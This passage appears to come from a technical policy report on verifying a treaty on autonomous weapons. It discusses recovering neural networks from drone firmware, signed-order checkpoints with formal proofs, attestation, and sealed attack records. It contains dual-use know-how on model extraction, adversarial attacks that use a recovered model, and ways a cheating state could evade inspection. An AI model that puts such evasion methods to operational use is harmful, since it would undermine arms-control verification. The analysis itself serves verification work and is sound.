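DnD uses memory addresses to establish how the layers connect. If one operation writes to addresses that another reads, the two are connected. If an operation reads numbers that no earlier operation wrote, those numbers are either the input picture or the operation's weights, and DnD copies out the weights.

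The researchers tested DnD on three image classifiers, compiled for three types of processor with two compilers. This gave 15 programs, because one compiler did not support one of the processors. All 15 recovered networks had the same structure as the originals and gave the same labels on 10,000 test inputs. The largest had 3.4 million weights, slightly more than YOLO11n. DnD supported every operation in 30 models from a wider set of 37 common ones.

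In a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues copied a program from a microcontroller board through its debugging port and recovered a classifier from it. The board's chip belongs to the same NXP family as the flight controller in the DJI Mini 2, a popular consumer drone.

Another tool, BTD, had similar success. According to *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022), it recovers the types of operation, their connections and the weights. Almost all the recovered models could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically. BTD only handles x86 processors, which are common in PCs but less so in small drones.

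These results do not cover the hardware that matters most in Ukraine. DnD cannot read code for AI accelerators, so it would not recover a model compiled for a Jetson's graphics processor. It also does not attempt encrypted or deliberately scrambled code. If the board still works, the examiner can instead feed test pictures into the drone's own software and record its output. This reveals what the model recognises but not its structure, and the examiner could miss a category that none of the pictures contained.

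More recent tools use AI for part of the analysis. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a decompiler that identifies each operation by combining measurements of the running program with a language model's interpretation of the code. The decompiler also handles networks with integer weights, which are common on small devices, and recovers models that behave very similarly to the originals. A language model can misread a function, but the examiner can catch serious mistakes by comparing the outputs of the recovered model and the original on the same pictures, as Wu and colleagues did.

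### Why the same detector can have different uses

An examiner who has recovered a detector and found that it recognises lorries still does not know what the drone does with that information. The same model, with the same weights, could have any of these uses:

| Use | Where the detector's output goes | Who or what chooses the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising an operator | To the operator's screen, as boxes around objects | The operator |
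| Steering the last seconds of flight | To the autopilot, after the operator has marked an object | The operator |
| Choosing the target | To a routine that ranks the objects and starts an attack | The software |

The difference may lie in a few dozen lines of code outside the model. An examiner would look for where the software stores the current target and find out what can write to it. If only a message from the operator can, the detector is advising or steering, but if a ranking routine can too, the drone can choose for itself. One drone may contain both routes and a setting that switches between them. The Geneva understanding is that the characterisation depends on capability, so the setting at the time of inspection would not matter much.

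Steering is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Suppose an operator marks a lorry, which then disappears behind trees for two seconds. When the picture clears, the software locks onto the most similar object in view. If that is a different lorry, the software has chosen the target, although the programmers may only have meant to make tracking more reliable. The examiner would have to read the code for reacquiring a lost target and find out how far it can stray from the original object.

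Hardware can narrow the possibilities. A drone without a video transmitter cannot be showing detection boxes to an operator. The Molniya's missing antennas therefore suggested autonomy, although a drone without antennas could also be flying to coordinates entered before launch.

### Working backwards from the weapon

To find out what can fire the weapon, the examiner can work backwards from the weapon. A current through a particular wire launches the missile or sets off the detonator. The examiner finds the switch for that current, the chip that controls the switch and the firmware instruction that operates the switch. Analysis software can then list the function that contains this instruction, the functions that call it, and so on. The software can miss some calls because programs sometimes calculate a function's address only while running, so the examiner also has to test the device.

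There are often several routes, each ending at a source such as a radio message, a stored flight plan, a maintenance routine or the output of a model. For example, ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, has a command that moves a servo, a small motor that could open a release hook. The command can come from the ground station, another computer on the drone or a list of instructions the operator loaded before take-off. An examiner who found only the radio route could wrongly conclude that a human must send the command during the flight.

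The labels on a drone's internal messages do not reliably show where a command came from. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) analyses the format that DJI, the leading maker of consumer drones, uses for commands between a drone's components. Each message contains a sender code, a receiver code, the command and a checksum. A checksum detects transmission errors, but any program written to use the format can calculate one. A fire command labelled as coming from the remote control could therefore have come from an onboard computer, unless something else in the drone prevents this.

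### Verification zones and checkpoints

Tracing every route through a complex weapon would take a long time and expose many secrets. Mittelsteadt proposes that states instead design weapons with *verification zones*, which inspectors may examine, and *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. They would then only have to show that no quarantine zone can control the functions that the treaty reserves for humans.

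His example is a military drone that must not use force without a human decision. The subsystem that releases the weapons is a verification zone, while irrelevant subsystems such as fuel management are quarantine zones. The inspector checks that the release subsystem contains no AI and then traces its inputs. The inspector can confirm that AI has no control over the use of force if instructions arrive only from another verification zone without AI, but not if any arrive from a quarantine zone.

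This rule causes a problem for the drone with a missile under each wing. The operator's command arrives by radio, and on many drones the radio passes it to the onboard computer, which forwards it to the release subsystem. That computer also processes the camera images, so the owner will want to keep it closed to inspectors. The drone would then fail the inspection even if its software complied with the treaty.

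Mittelsteadt offers two solutions. The designers can physically separate the zones by leaving no wire between the onboard computer and the release subsystem, in which case the drone would need a separate radio receiver for fire commands. Or they can install a *checkpoint*, an interface that all instructions to the release subsystem must pass through and that blocks any from unauthorised sources. The checkpoint's code could be short enough for an inspector to read in full.

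He leaves the design of the checkpoint open, apart from suggesting authentication. One possibility is to have the operator's console attach a digital signature to each order. Only a device with the console's secret key can produce the signature, but the checkpoint can verify it without having that key. The onboard computer could then carry orders from the radio to the checkpoint but could not forge them. The checkpoint would release a missile only if:

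1. the signature on the order is valid
2. the order's serial number is higher than that of any order already used, so that nobody can replay an old one
3. the order is no more than ten seconds old
4. the target in the order matches the target loaded into the missile.

The fourth condition matters because Mittelsteadt also describes "centaur checkpoints", which accept some instructions from AI but not others. In his example, a navigation AI may send target coordinates but not the instruction to fire. Such a checkpoint would be too permissive for a treaty about selecting targets, because an operator could approve an attack on one vehicle and the AI could then supply the coordinates of another.

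The scheme suits drones that carry missiles or bombs better than one-way attack drones, which make up much of what investigators recover in Ukraine. One-way attack drones have no separate release. The fuse goes off on impact, so whatever steers the drone in its last seconds determines what it hits. A checkpoint on the fuse could require a human order before arming, but a drone that armed on command and then chose its own target would still pass. To prevent that, the verification zone would have to include the steering, where armies most want both AI and secrecy.

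### Proving that a checkpoint works

An inspector can read a few hundred lines of code and still miss a mistake. Testing doesn't settle the matter either, because a 64-byte order has 2⁵¹² possible values. A *formal proof* covers all of them at once. Engineers state in mathematical form what the code must do, write an argument that it always does so, and have a program called a proof checker confirm every step. For the checkpoint above, the statement would be roughly:

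release at time t ⇒ there is an order m such that valid(m), unused(m), age(m, t) ≤ 10 seconds and target(m) = loaded target

In words, the missile never leaves the rail unless the checkpoint has received an order that meets all four conditions.

Until recently such proofs took a great deal of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code. But a checkpoint should be much smaller. If it had 500 lines and each line took the same amount of work, the proof would take a little over one person-year, which any state that builds armed drones could afford.

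AI has further reduced the effort this work takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and a partner, Theorem, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from those libraries. They establish that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition written into the code that must hold whenever the program reaches that point.

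The assertions make this result relevant to weapons. Engineers could write the four conditions as an assertion immediately before the instruction that releases the missile, and a proof that the assertion never fails would then prove the rule. Proving only that a checkpoint never crashes would be of limited use, because it could run without crashing and still release a missile without an order. If the test program took a sequence of 64-byte orders as its input, 64 megabytes would hold a million of them.

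The checkpoint differs from the programs that Claude worked on, but the differences look manageable. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified description of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. A checkpoint would probably run without Linux, which makes the proof easier. But it would also read a clock and switch a current, and engineers would have to describe that hardware mathematically too.

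Proofs about compiled code also help inspectors detect a rigged compiler. A state could show inspectors harmless source code and use such a compiler to insert a back door. Because the proof concerns the bytes that the processor executes, the assertion could fail and expose the back door. In October 2026 the security company Zellic published a proof covering the behaviour of a complete program for x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives not having to trust the compiler as one reason for working at this level.

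States that distrust each other would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker is a small program that rejects invalid proofs, so it does not matter if the AI makes things up. The state that owns the drone could write the proof with any AI, and each inspecting state could run it through its own checker.

The inspectors would still have to agree on what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right properties and assumptions. If negotiators forgot the condition about serial numbers, for example, the checker would accept a proof for a checkpoint that fired twice on one order. Such faults are also hard to find by other means. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026),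 software that breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave rarely produces the failures that automated tools detect. The company tested four ways of finding these faults with language models, and the simplest worked best. Inspectors could use the same approach to look for gaps in the list of conditions before anyone starts on the proof.

A proof also does not cover the rest of the drone, which could have a second wire to the missile that bypasses the checkpoint, or a chip that behaves differently from its description. Inspectors would have to trace the wiring themselves, confirm that the checkpoint's memory contains the exact code in the proof, and have a way to detect later changes.

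### Encryption and self-destruction

An owner can prevent much of this analysis by encrypting the firmware. DJI encrypts and signs its firmware, using different keys for different parts. Schiller and colleagues confirmed that some keys leaked by hobbyists could decrypt parts of it, but the firmware for the radio chip's two processors was available only in encrypted form.

Encryption protects a switched-off drone better than a running one, because a processor has to decrypt code before running it. An examiner with a working drone can also look for flaws that give access from inside. Schiller and colleagues sent DJI devices large numbers of machine-generated commands and watched the controller's phone app for unexpected changes. Using this and other methods, they found 16 flaws in four of the five devices they tested, some of which gave them full control of the software. DJI has since fixed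 the flaws. A military drone may be better protected, and it may not survive long enough to be tested this way.

Drones can also destroy the evidence. A one-way attack drone normally does so when its warhead explodes, so examiners depend on duds and on drones that crash or that air defences bring down intact. A designer can also make the drone erase its encryption key when someone opens the casing. The key is a few dozen bytes long, so erasing it takes a fraction of a second and leaves the rest of the memory unreadable.

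Examiners have no good technical way to get past a well-designed system of this kind. In an inspection by consent, the treaty could require the owner to disable the self-destruction and decrypt the verification zones. With captured weapons, examiners have to hope that the owner made mistakes. Among thousands of drones there will be some, such as the unencrypted storage that Ukrainian officials reported in the Molniya. Examiners should not treat encryption as evidence of a violation, because any army would encrypt the firmware of a remotely operated drone to stop the enemy from copying it or taking control.

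### Secrecy

Wu and colleagues measured how much a copy of a model helps someone who wants to fool the original. They made small changes to test pictures to mislead the classifier on the microcontroller board. Changes made without access to the model reduced its accuracy from 88.4% to 57.3%, while changes of the same size made using the recovered model reduced it to 11.4%. The effect would probably be smaller with real camouflage, because paint on a vehicle is much harder to control than pixels in a picture.

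Verification zones avoid this risk because the model can stay in a quarantine zone. If the checkpoint works, inspectors do not need to know what the model recognises. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their secret technology out of the zones they agree to open. In his analogy, Apple would be much more willing to show inspectors the code for the iPhone's flashlight app than the code for its operating system.

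An enemy who has read the checkpoint's code could look for a way to block or trigger it. The proof would help protect against this. If the design is sound, its security depends on the secret key rather than on hiding the code, as with the encryption that protects online banking. The enemy could still block the checkpoint by jamming the radio, but that's true of any remotely operated drone.

This reply does not work for a rule against target profiles that represent people, because under that rule the model could not stay in a closed zone. Inspectors might test the model on the owner's premises, using agreed pictures and without taking a copy. They would still learn something about its weaknesses from the pictures it got wrong.

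### Systems that nobody can divide

Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide into zones, and that forcing all instructions through one point could slow them down. He suggests that states introduce the zones gradually as they develop new weapons, and that they agree on standard labels, accessible compartments and clear comments in the code. He notes that arms control has required slow and costly changes before, such as the destruction of American chemical weapons, which the United States expected to finish in 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

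This objection is more serious for some weapons than for others. The DJI Mini 2 has separate chips for flight control, video and radio, which exchange commands over cables. A designer could place a checkpoint on one of those connections without rebuilding everything else. The delay need not matter either, because a modern microcontroller checks a signature in well under a second.

Dividing the software into zones would be harder on cheap attack drones. If a single Jetson detects the target, tracks it and steers the drone, those routines share a processor, memory and an operating system, so a flaw in one could give it control over the others. Separating them would mean adding another computer and redesigning the steering. Designers also change these drones every few weeks, while a treaty organisation might need months to agree on zones for a single version. Introducing zones gradually looks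 plausible for large drones that stay in service for decades, but for the drones that carry out most attacks in Ukraine, it would require a standard checkpoint module that manufacturers could fit to many designs.

### Automated commands from outside the drone

Even a perfect checkpoint shows only that an order came from a device with the right key. The drone could send its video to a computer on the ground that runs a detector, picks a target and signs an order to fire. The drone's firmware would be identical to that of a drone under human control, and every proof about its checkpoint would still hold.

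Physical separation cannot solve this, because a remotely operated weapon has to accept orders from outside. Inspectors therefore cannot confirm from the drone alone that it meets Mittelsteadt's condition that the critical subsystem be cut off from any external AI. The legal question is easier, because the Geneva draft characterises an autonomous weapon as a *system* of weapons and other technology, which could include the computer on the ground.

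Inspectors could extend the verification zone to the control station. The console could keep its signing key in a chip that never reveals it, and sign an order only when someone presses a physical button. This would make cheating harder but not prevent it, because a small motor could press the button in place of a person. A person could also press it once a second without looking at the screen, which would satisfy the checkpoint but hardly count as human control.

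A state that moved its AI to the ground would, however, give up one of the main military advantages of autonomy, because its drones could no longer attack when the enemy jammed the radio link. It would keep the other big advantage, that a few people could run attacks by hundreds of drones. With the AI on the ground, inspectors would find nothing wrong with the drones and would have to look for evidence in the control station's records or in the timing of the orders.

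## Detecting changes after inspection and recording who ordered each attack

Inspectors can read a checkpoint's code, trace the wiring around it and run the proof through their own checker, but minutes after they leave, a technician could plug a laptop into the drone and load a version that fires without an order. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the *software update problem* in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report.

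Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. That argument is less reassuring now because engineers can run target-selection software in the background on a remotely operated drone and compare its choices with the operator's, while an observer would see only ordinary flights.

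An inspector can respond by checking the device repeatedly, or by leaving the device alone and checking its attacks.

### Comparing hashes of the code

Mittelsteadt proposes that the inspector hash the approved code, keep the hash, and hash the code again at the next visit. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the code.

If the drone hashes its own memory, a cheating owner can install software that ignores the memory and returns the old hash. The inspector would therefore have to read the memory chip directly, with a clip and reader like those used on the Holy Stone drones, and calculate the hash on a computer that both sides trust. This requires opening the drone, which an army might tolerate for a few drones once or twice a year.

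To detect changes between inspections, Mittelsteadt imagines a "hashing device" on the weapon that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result. He calls the idea theoretical and somewhat invasive. Wartime use raises a more serious problem, because an enemy could use any regular broadcast to locate the drone, so the device would have to store its hashes until the drone landed.

Legitimate updates cause a bigger problem. If engineers correct one digit in a battery warning, the hash changes as completely as if they had added an autonomous mode, so an inspector has to examine every new version. If a treaty covered 30 types of drone, each updated monthly, inspectors would have to examine 360 versions a year. The work becomes manageable if the hash covers only a verification zone, as Mittelsteadt allows. A checkpoint of a few hundred lines might go unchanged for years while engineers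 update the navigation and recognition software every week.

### One attestation exchange

With *attestation*, a device gives cryptographic proof of which software it has loaded, and nobody has to open it. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the usual procedure for small devices. Applied to the checkpoint on a drone, it would go like this:

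1. The inspector's computer generates a long random number, the *challenge*, and sends it to the checkpoint.
2. A small routine in the checkpoint's read-only memory combines the challenge with the entire program memory and a secret key, and calculates a short code.
3. The checkpoint sends the code back.
4. The inspector's computer repeats the calculation with the approved software and compares the results.

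In symbols, the code is:

H = MAC_K(challenge ‖ program memory)

A MAC (message authentication code) works like a hash but also depends on a secret key, K. The symbol ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined end to end.

If the owner records a correct answer, loads different software and replays the recording at a later check, the answer will be wrong because each check uses a new random number as its challenge.

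The inspector needs a full copy of the approved software to repeat this calculation. That is acceptable for a verification zone, whose code the inspector has already read. For secret code, the device could hash its memory first and then combine the hash with the challenge, so the inspector would need only the approved hash.

The method also depends on the drone's ordinary software being unable to read the key. A forbidden program with the key could calculate the right answer from a saved copy of the approved code. In VRASED, the design that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon build on, only the read-only routine can use the key. A hardware circuit watches seven signals inside the processor and resets the chip if any program breaks the rules. It also prevents changes to the memory once the calculation has started, so a hidden program can't avoid detection by moving.

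Security researchers designed attestation to find malware on a device whose owner is honest. Under a treaty, the owner is a state that might cheat and has a laboratory to help it do so. If the state knew the device's secret key, it could answer the inspectors' challenge from a laptop while the drone flew with other software. If the inspectors also had the key, they could fabricate a wrong answer. A treaty would therefore need a chip that generates its own private key while both sides watch, and signs answers that anyone can check.

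*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists other known attacks that an attestation scheme for small drones must resist, including bypassing the software signature check at start-up. It leaves fleet-scale methods to future research, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes several proposed protocols for checking the drones in a swarm together.

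### Why the approved code may not be the code that runs

A genuine answer shows that the memory the routine measured contains the approved code, but other software may still control the weapon, for instance through a second wire to the missile.

What a check of stored firmware can detect also depends on the type of processor. A small microcontroller executes instructions directly from its program memory, so checking that memory covers all the code it can run. A computer such as a Jetson first copies programs from storage into working memory, so its storage can match the approved hash while the processor runs code that arrived over a cable or by radio.

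Settings and model weights are also easy to miss, because computers usually store them separately from the program. Switching a drone from manual to autonomous mode might change only a single byte outside the measured range. Inspectors would have to measure the settings too, and the weights if the treaty restricts what the model may recognise.

An attestation answer reflects the memory only at the moment of the calculation. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware can erase itself when it detects an incoming request. A drone's owner could likewise use a forbidden version for a week and restore the approved one before the check.

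RATA is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. No software can alter this record, and the attestation answer covers it. Suppose a drone passes a check on 3 March, the owner declares an update on 20 April, and the next check is on 10 June. If the last change was on 20 April, the code has stayed the same since the declared update. If it was on 9 June, somebody made an undeclared change, even if every byte now matches the approved code, because restoring that code is also recorded as a change.

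However, the circuit records only the latest change. An owner could load a forbidden version on 4 March, use it for six weeks and overwrite it with the declared update on 20 April, and a check in June would show nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to check immediately before every authorised update as well as after it, which is another reason to keep the attested code small and stable.

RATA has a formally verified implementation, but it is designed for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, which might be enough for a checkpoint but not for the software that recognises targets.

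*CASU* (2022) describes a stricter design that prevents any change to the code while the device is running unless the verifier has authorised the update. Under a treaty, the verifier would be an international body or a rival state, and it could veto a software fix during a war. No army is likely to accept that for a whole drone. The design would also not be enough on its own. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that blocking changes at runtime doesn't stop someone with physical access from reprogramming the chip directly.

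Drones in combat may be out of contact for long periods. *ERASMUS* (2017) proposes that such devices measure themselves on a schedule and hand over the results later. Nobody has to protect the stored results, because a missing or altered one is a sign of tampering. That sign is less reliable in a war, where results can also go missing because drones crash or batteries fail. The schedule also needs a clock that the owner can't reset. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that measuring often enough to close the gaps between measurements could leave the processor too little time for its real work.

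### Fingerprints for models, and models tied to one device

If a treaty restricts what a drone's model may recognise, inspectors have to know that the model they tested is the one on board. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each approved model a *fingerprint*, essentially its hash, and having the hardware show the fingerprint of the model it has loaded. Inspectors would probably need physical access to the drone.

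A readable model on a drone is easy to steal, so Harack and colleagues' least speculative version adds encryption. In a facility that both sides have checked, technicians confirm the model's fingerprint and load the model. The device encrypts it with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the inspectors record the fingerprint of the encrypted version. They can later check that fingerprint against a drone in a hangar, or against wreckage if the memory chip survives, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that does this, and they optimistically estimate that developing it would take several years of focused work.

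They also discuss tying an encrypted model permanently to one device, so that nobody can copy the model elsewhere or run a different one on that hardware. They call this speculative. In one version, the chip derives its key from tiny physical irregularities in a surrounding enclosure. Opening or deforming the enclosure destroys the key. After loading the model, technicians blow fuses inside the chip so that it can never accept another model.

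It is not known whether the enclosure would survive normal use. Vibration or heat that deformed it slightly would disable the drone. Pairing would also make updates impossible, which Harack and colleagues regard as a major technical and political problem. If an enemy changed its camouflage, for example, an army would have to replace the chips in every drone.

Another proposed check, a timed challenge, needs no trust in a hardware key. The inspector sends a calculation that a chip can finish within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model is already in its memory. Loading a large model takes seconds, so a chip that had been running another model would answer late. This might work in a data centre, but drones use much smaller models. YOLO11n, for example, takes up 2.6 megabytes at one byte per weight, and storage that delivers 100 megabytes per second could load it in 26 milliseconds.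 A drone could also keep both the declared model and another one in memory.

Even a perfect fingerprint bears only on the model claim, not on the trigger claim.

### Checking attacks instead of devices

Gubrud (2014) reported in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that when states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, people often remarked that verification would require software inspections no nation would permit. He and Altmann had already proposed an alternative. After an attack, the treaty organisation would ask for evidence that a human had ordered it, instead of inspecting the drone's software.

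Kallenborn similarly wants verification to concentrate on use rather than production. Checking production makes sense for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which need special materials and equipment, but a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the state keeps two records. The first, saved at the control station, contains the video and other data that the operator saw, a second video showing the operator's hands and the console, the commands that the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored in physical keys that each of them has to guard and that the weapon needs to work. The second record, saved on the drone, contains data from the weapon system around the moment of firing.

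The state keeps both records. Next to each recorder is a *glass box*, a sealed device whose hardware and software are public. The box at the control station hashes the operator's record and attaches the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a *use-of-force identifier*. The box on the drone detects the launch, records the time and stores a hash of the weapon's data. The control station then sends its identifier to the drone's box, which stores it.

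The treaty organisation collects the contents of the boxes during inspections and checks that the boxes still work. Altmann added in 2024 that the organisation could also download the contents from a national server. The organisation later asks for the original records, either at random or because something about an attack looked suspicious.

### One attack with times

Take a drone that fires a missile at a lorry. The times are invented.

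| Time | Event | Where the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:06:08.4 | The saved part of the operator's record begins | Control station |
| 14:06:31.2 | The operator marks the lorry | Control station |
| 14:06:38.4 | The operator orders the attack | Control station and its glass box |
| 14:06:39.1 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone and its glass box |
| 14:06:39.5 | The control station sends the identifier | Control station's glass box |
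| 14:06:40.2 | The identifier reaches the drone | Drone's glass box |

Eight months later the treaty organisation requests the records. It hashes them and compares the results with the hashes it already has. It confirms that the order came before the launch and that the drone's box contains the control station's identifier. Each check can fail for innocent reasons as well as guilty ones:

| Finding | Possible violation | Innocent explanation |
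| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator's record does not match its hash | Someone edited it | The file is damaged |
| The launch was at 14:06:37.9, before the order | The drone fired by itself | The clocks disagreed |
| The drone's box shows a launch but no identifier | No control station was involved | The enemy jammed the link after the launch |
| The control station has an identifier but the drone's box shows no launch | Someone invented an order, or disabled the drone's box | The missile failed to fire |

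A mismatched hash shows that the record has changed but not how. If the state cut ten seconds in which the operator tried to stop the attack, the organisation could not recover them from the hash.

Comparing the times requires accurate clocks. Here the order precedes the launch by 0.7 seconds, but over a short radio link the gap might be 20 milliseconds. A quartz clock accurate to one part in a million can drift by 86 milliseconds a day, so the boxes would need to synchronise several times a day. Satellite time signals would be unreliable for this in a war where both sides jam and imitate them.

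The missing identifier is the hardest case to interpret. The control station sends it after the attack, so brief jamming at that moment leaves the same gap as an autonomous launch. To fix this, the designers could have the control station's box hash the video as it arrives and put the latest hash into the signed order. The drone's checkpoint would block firing without that hash, so the drone's box would hold evidence of the order before the missile left.

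This would also give stronger evidence of whether the order caused the launch. In Gubrud and Altmann's version, a matching pair of times shows only that the order could have caused it. A drone that had already chosen the lorry could still have fired by itself 0.7 seconds after the operator pressed the button.

### Weapons destroyed in the attack

A one-way attack drone destroys its own glass box, so Altmann proposes that it immediately send its pre-attack data to the control station, which would store the data and calculate both hashes. He says the rules for this variant still have to be worked out.

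The variant loses much of the scheme's strength, because both records now come from one place under the owner's control. A state that fabricated the operator's record could fabricate the drone's record on the same computer. A signing chip on the drone would help, since the control station could store the drone's messages but not forge them. The record would still end when the link did, and small drones often lose contact as they descend behind trees or buildings. The software may switch from one lorry to another in those last seconds. One-way drones carry out so many of the attacks in Ukraine that this variant would usually apply in a similar war.

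### Staged and missing records

A glass box seals whatever data the state feeds into it, true or false. The state has little time to forge that data, because the box calculates the hash seconds after the attack. A fake would have to be ready by then and match the separate record on the drone. A state that planned ahead could still replace the camera's picture before it reached the box. Weir (2026), in *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, explores cryptographic ways to show that nobody has manipulated recorded video. If the camera signed each frame, the state would have to stage a false scene in front of the lens.

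Captured drones provide a check on a state's attack records that the state does not control. Kallenborn notes that investigators may recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from them. If the captor's copy of a log differed from the sealed record of an attack run, one of the two would be false. The state cannot know which of its lost drones the enemy has recovered intact, so falsifying records would always be risky.

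To stop a state from deleting inconvenient attacks, the box could include the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = hash(recordₙ ‖ timeₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

If someone removed attack 57, the hash for attack 58 would no longer match. But the chain cannot reveal an attack that was never recorded in a glass box.

Unregistered weapons are therefore the biggest gap. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation, but a workshop could build and use drones without boxes. The organisation would notice only if someone reported an attack for which it held no identifier, and the state could then deny that the drone was its own. Still, if the treaty banned possession of armed drones without a registered box, inspectors or anyone who captured a drone could check for a violation by looking at it, without reading any software.

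According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Inspecting a million boxes at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 years for one inspector. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone that armies already record routinely, but less so for one that costs a few hundred dollars. For cheap drones, it would make more sense to put the box in the control station, which can serve hundreds of drones in turn, even though the evidence would be weaker.

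### An operator who approves everything

An operator who presses the button without looking at the screen would still produce complete, accurate records. Gubrud and Altmann identified this problem in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which relied on a human operator "selecting" the target. They asked whether the operator had to move a cursor onto the target or could just say "Go". They suggested requiring one unmistakable action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. In the worked example, those actions are 7.2 seconds apart.

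The record is more useful here than any inspection of the drone, because an investigator could see from it what was on the screen, how long the operator looked at it and how often the operator rejected a proposal. An operator who approved 300 targets in a row at two seconds each would be hard to defend. But a single quick approval proves little, since the operator may have been watching the same vehicle for an hour before the saved part of the record began.

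The treaty would also need a standard for judging the record. Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring that the commander be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or "preprocessing of raw data". Read literally, that would exclude almost any modern drone, because even ordinary digital video is compressed and corrected. A workable rule would have to allow image processing but forbid relying on the software's labels. An investigator could then check whether a person could have recognised the target from the picture without the labels.

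### Storage

Harack and colleagues think the storage needed on the weapon itself could be impractical, especially for systems that operate for months or years. Whether it is depends on how much the treaty requires states to keep. Thirty seconds of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 19 megabytes, so the two videos from the control station need about 38. A thousand attacks a day would fill about 14 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard disks. Continuous recording is harder to store because a single video stream produces 54 gigabytes a day, or nearly 10 terabytes in six months, and a weapon with no link would have to keep all of it on board.

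Short clips solve the storage problem but leave out the earlier instructions. If software had sorted through 50 vehicles and shown the operator only one, a clip that began afterwards would make it look as if the operator alone had chosen the target. States could save the mission settings and the list of proposed targets with the clip, since these take up very little space.

### Whether states would hand over the records

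Gubrud and Altmann assume that states will cooperate if the scheme strictly limits what it reveals. They expect a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database to find only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but each one is recorded with a time. Anyone who knew which control station had produced which identifiers could count its attacks and work out its crews' shifts. Harack and colleagues suggest bundling such data by day or week so that it does not expose the deployed fleet.

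The original records are much more sensitive because they would show how good the sensors are, how crews work and which targets a state considered worth attacking with a missile. Delaying their release by several months would make the tactical information out of date, but a camera's resolution remains sensitive for as long as the camera is in service. Altmann admits that nobody knows whether states would release the records even after such a delay.

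If the box hashed each part of a record separately and then hashed the list of hashes, a state could release the commands and the video of the operator's hands, keep the sensor video, and still prove that the released parts were authentic. Harack and colleagues mention a related structure, the Merkle tree, for combining records from many devices. A partial release would help establish that someone gave an order, but investigators would need to see what was on the screen to judge an operator who approves everything.

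Harack and colleagues would prefer a computer to check the sealed data against the rules without anyone seeing the data. They expect this to be extremely difficult, partly because legal requirements are hard to turn into calculations. If people did the checking instead, they would inevitably learn things about the state's operations, personnel and equipment that they did not need to know. Overall, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort.

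A sealed record can refute a false accusation, which gives states one selfish reason to cooperate. But a guilty state would say that artillery had destroyed the control station and its disks, and sometimes that would be true. The organisation would still have the hash but no record to compare it with. A treaty would have to specify how many lost records a state could report before they counted against it.

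### No known trial

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers, published *Verifying LAWS Regulation* in 2019. The four-page briefing discusses challenges and possible solutions but does not propose a verification regime. Harack and colleagues cite it for the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control, and for further concerns about keeping records in this way.

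Nobody appears to have published a prototype or field trial of a glass box, although the scheme dates from 2013 and uses mostly existing software. Altmann suggests starting with simulations and then testing hardware with governments' help, as the United Kingdom and Norway did when they rehearsed ways of verifying nuclear disarmament. States could also begin without a treaty by giving the hashes to a trusted intermediary, which would confirm a recording's authenticity on request. A trial on an ordinary training range would show how often jamming, clock errors and damaged files break the chain of evidence when nobody is cheating. Investigators would need that figure before they could treat a missing identifier as suspicious.

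## Measuring a device's electromagnetic and power emissions

Attestation and sealed records only work if hardware inside the drone produces accurate results. An inspector can also measure the drone from outside while its processor runs. Every working processor leaks some information through *side channels*, such as its power use, its timing and the weak radio waves that its circuits give off. Unlike the drone's radio transmissions, these waves are unintended, and researchers usually have to get within a few metres to pick them up.

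An inspector could use the emissions to detect that a drone's behavior has changed since the last inspection, which requires only an earlier recording for comparison. Identifying an AI model that the inspector has never seen is much harder, and a sensor capable of this may also make it possible to steal the model.

### How a calculation becomes a signal

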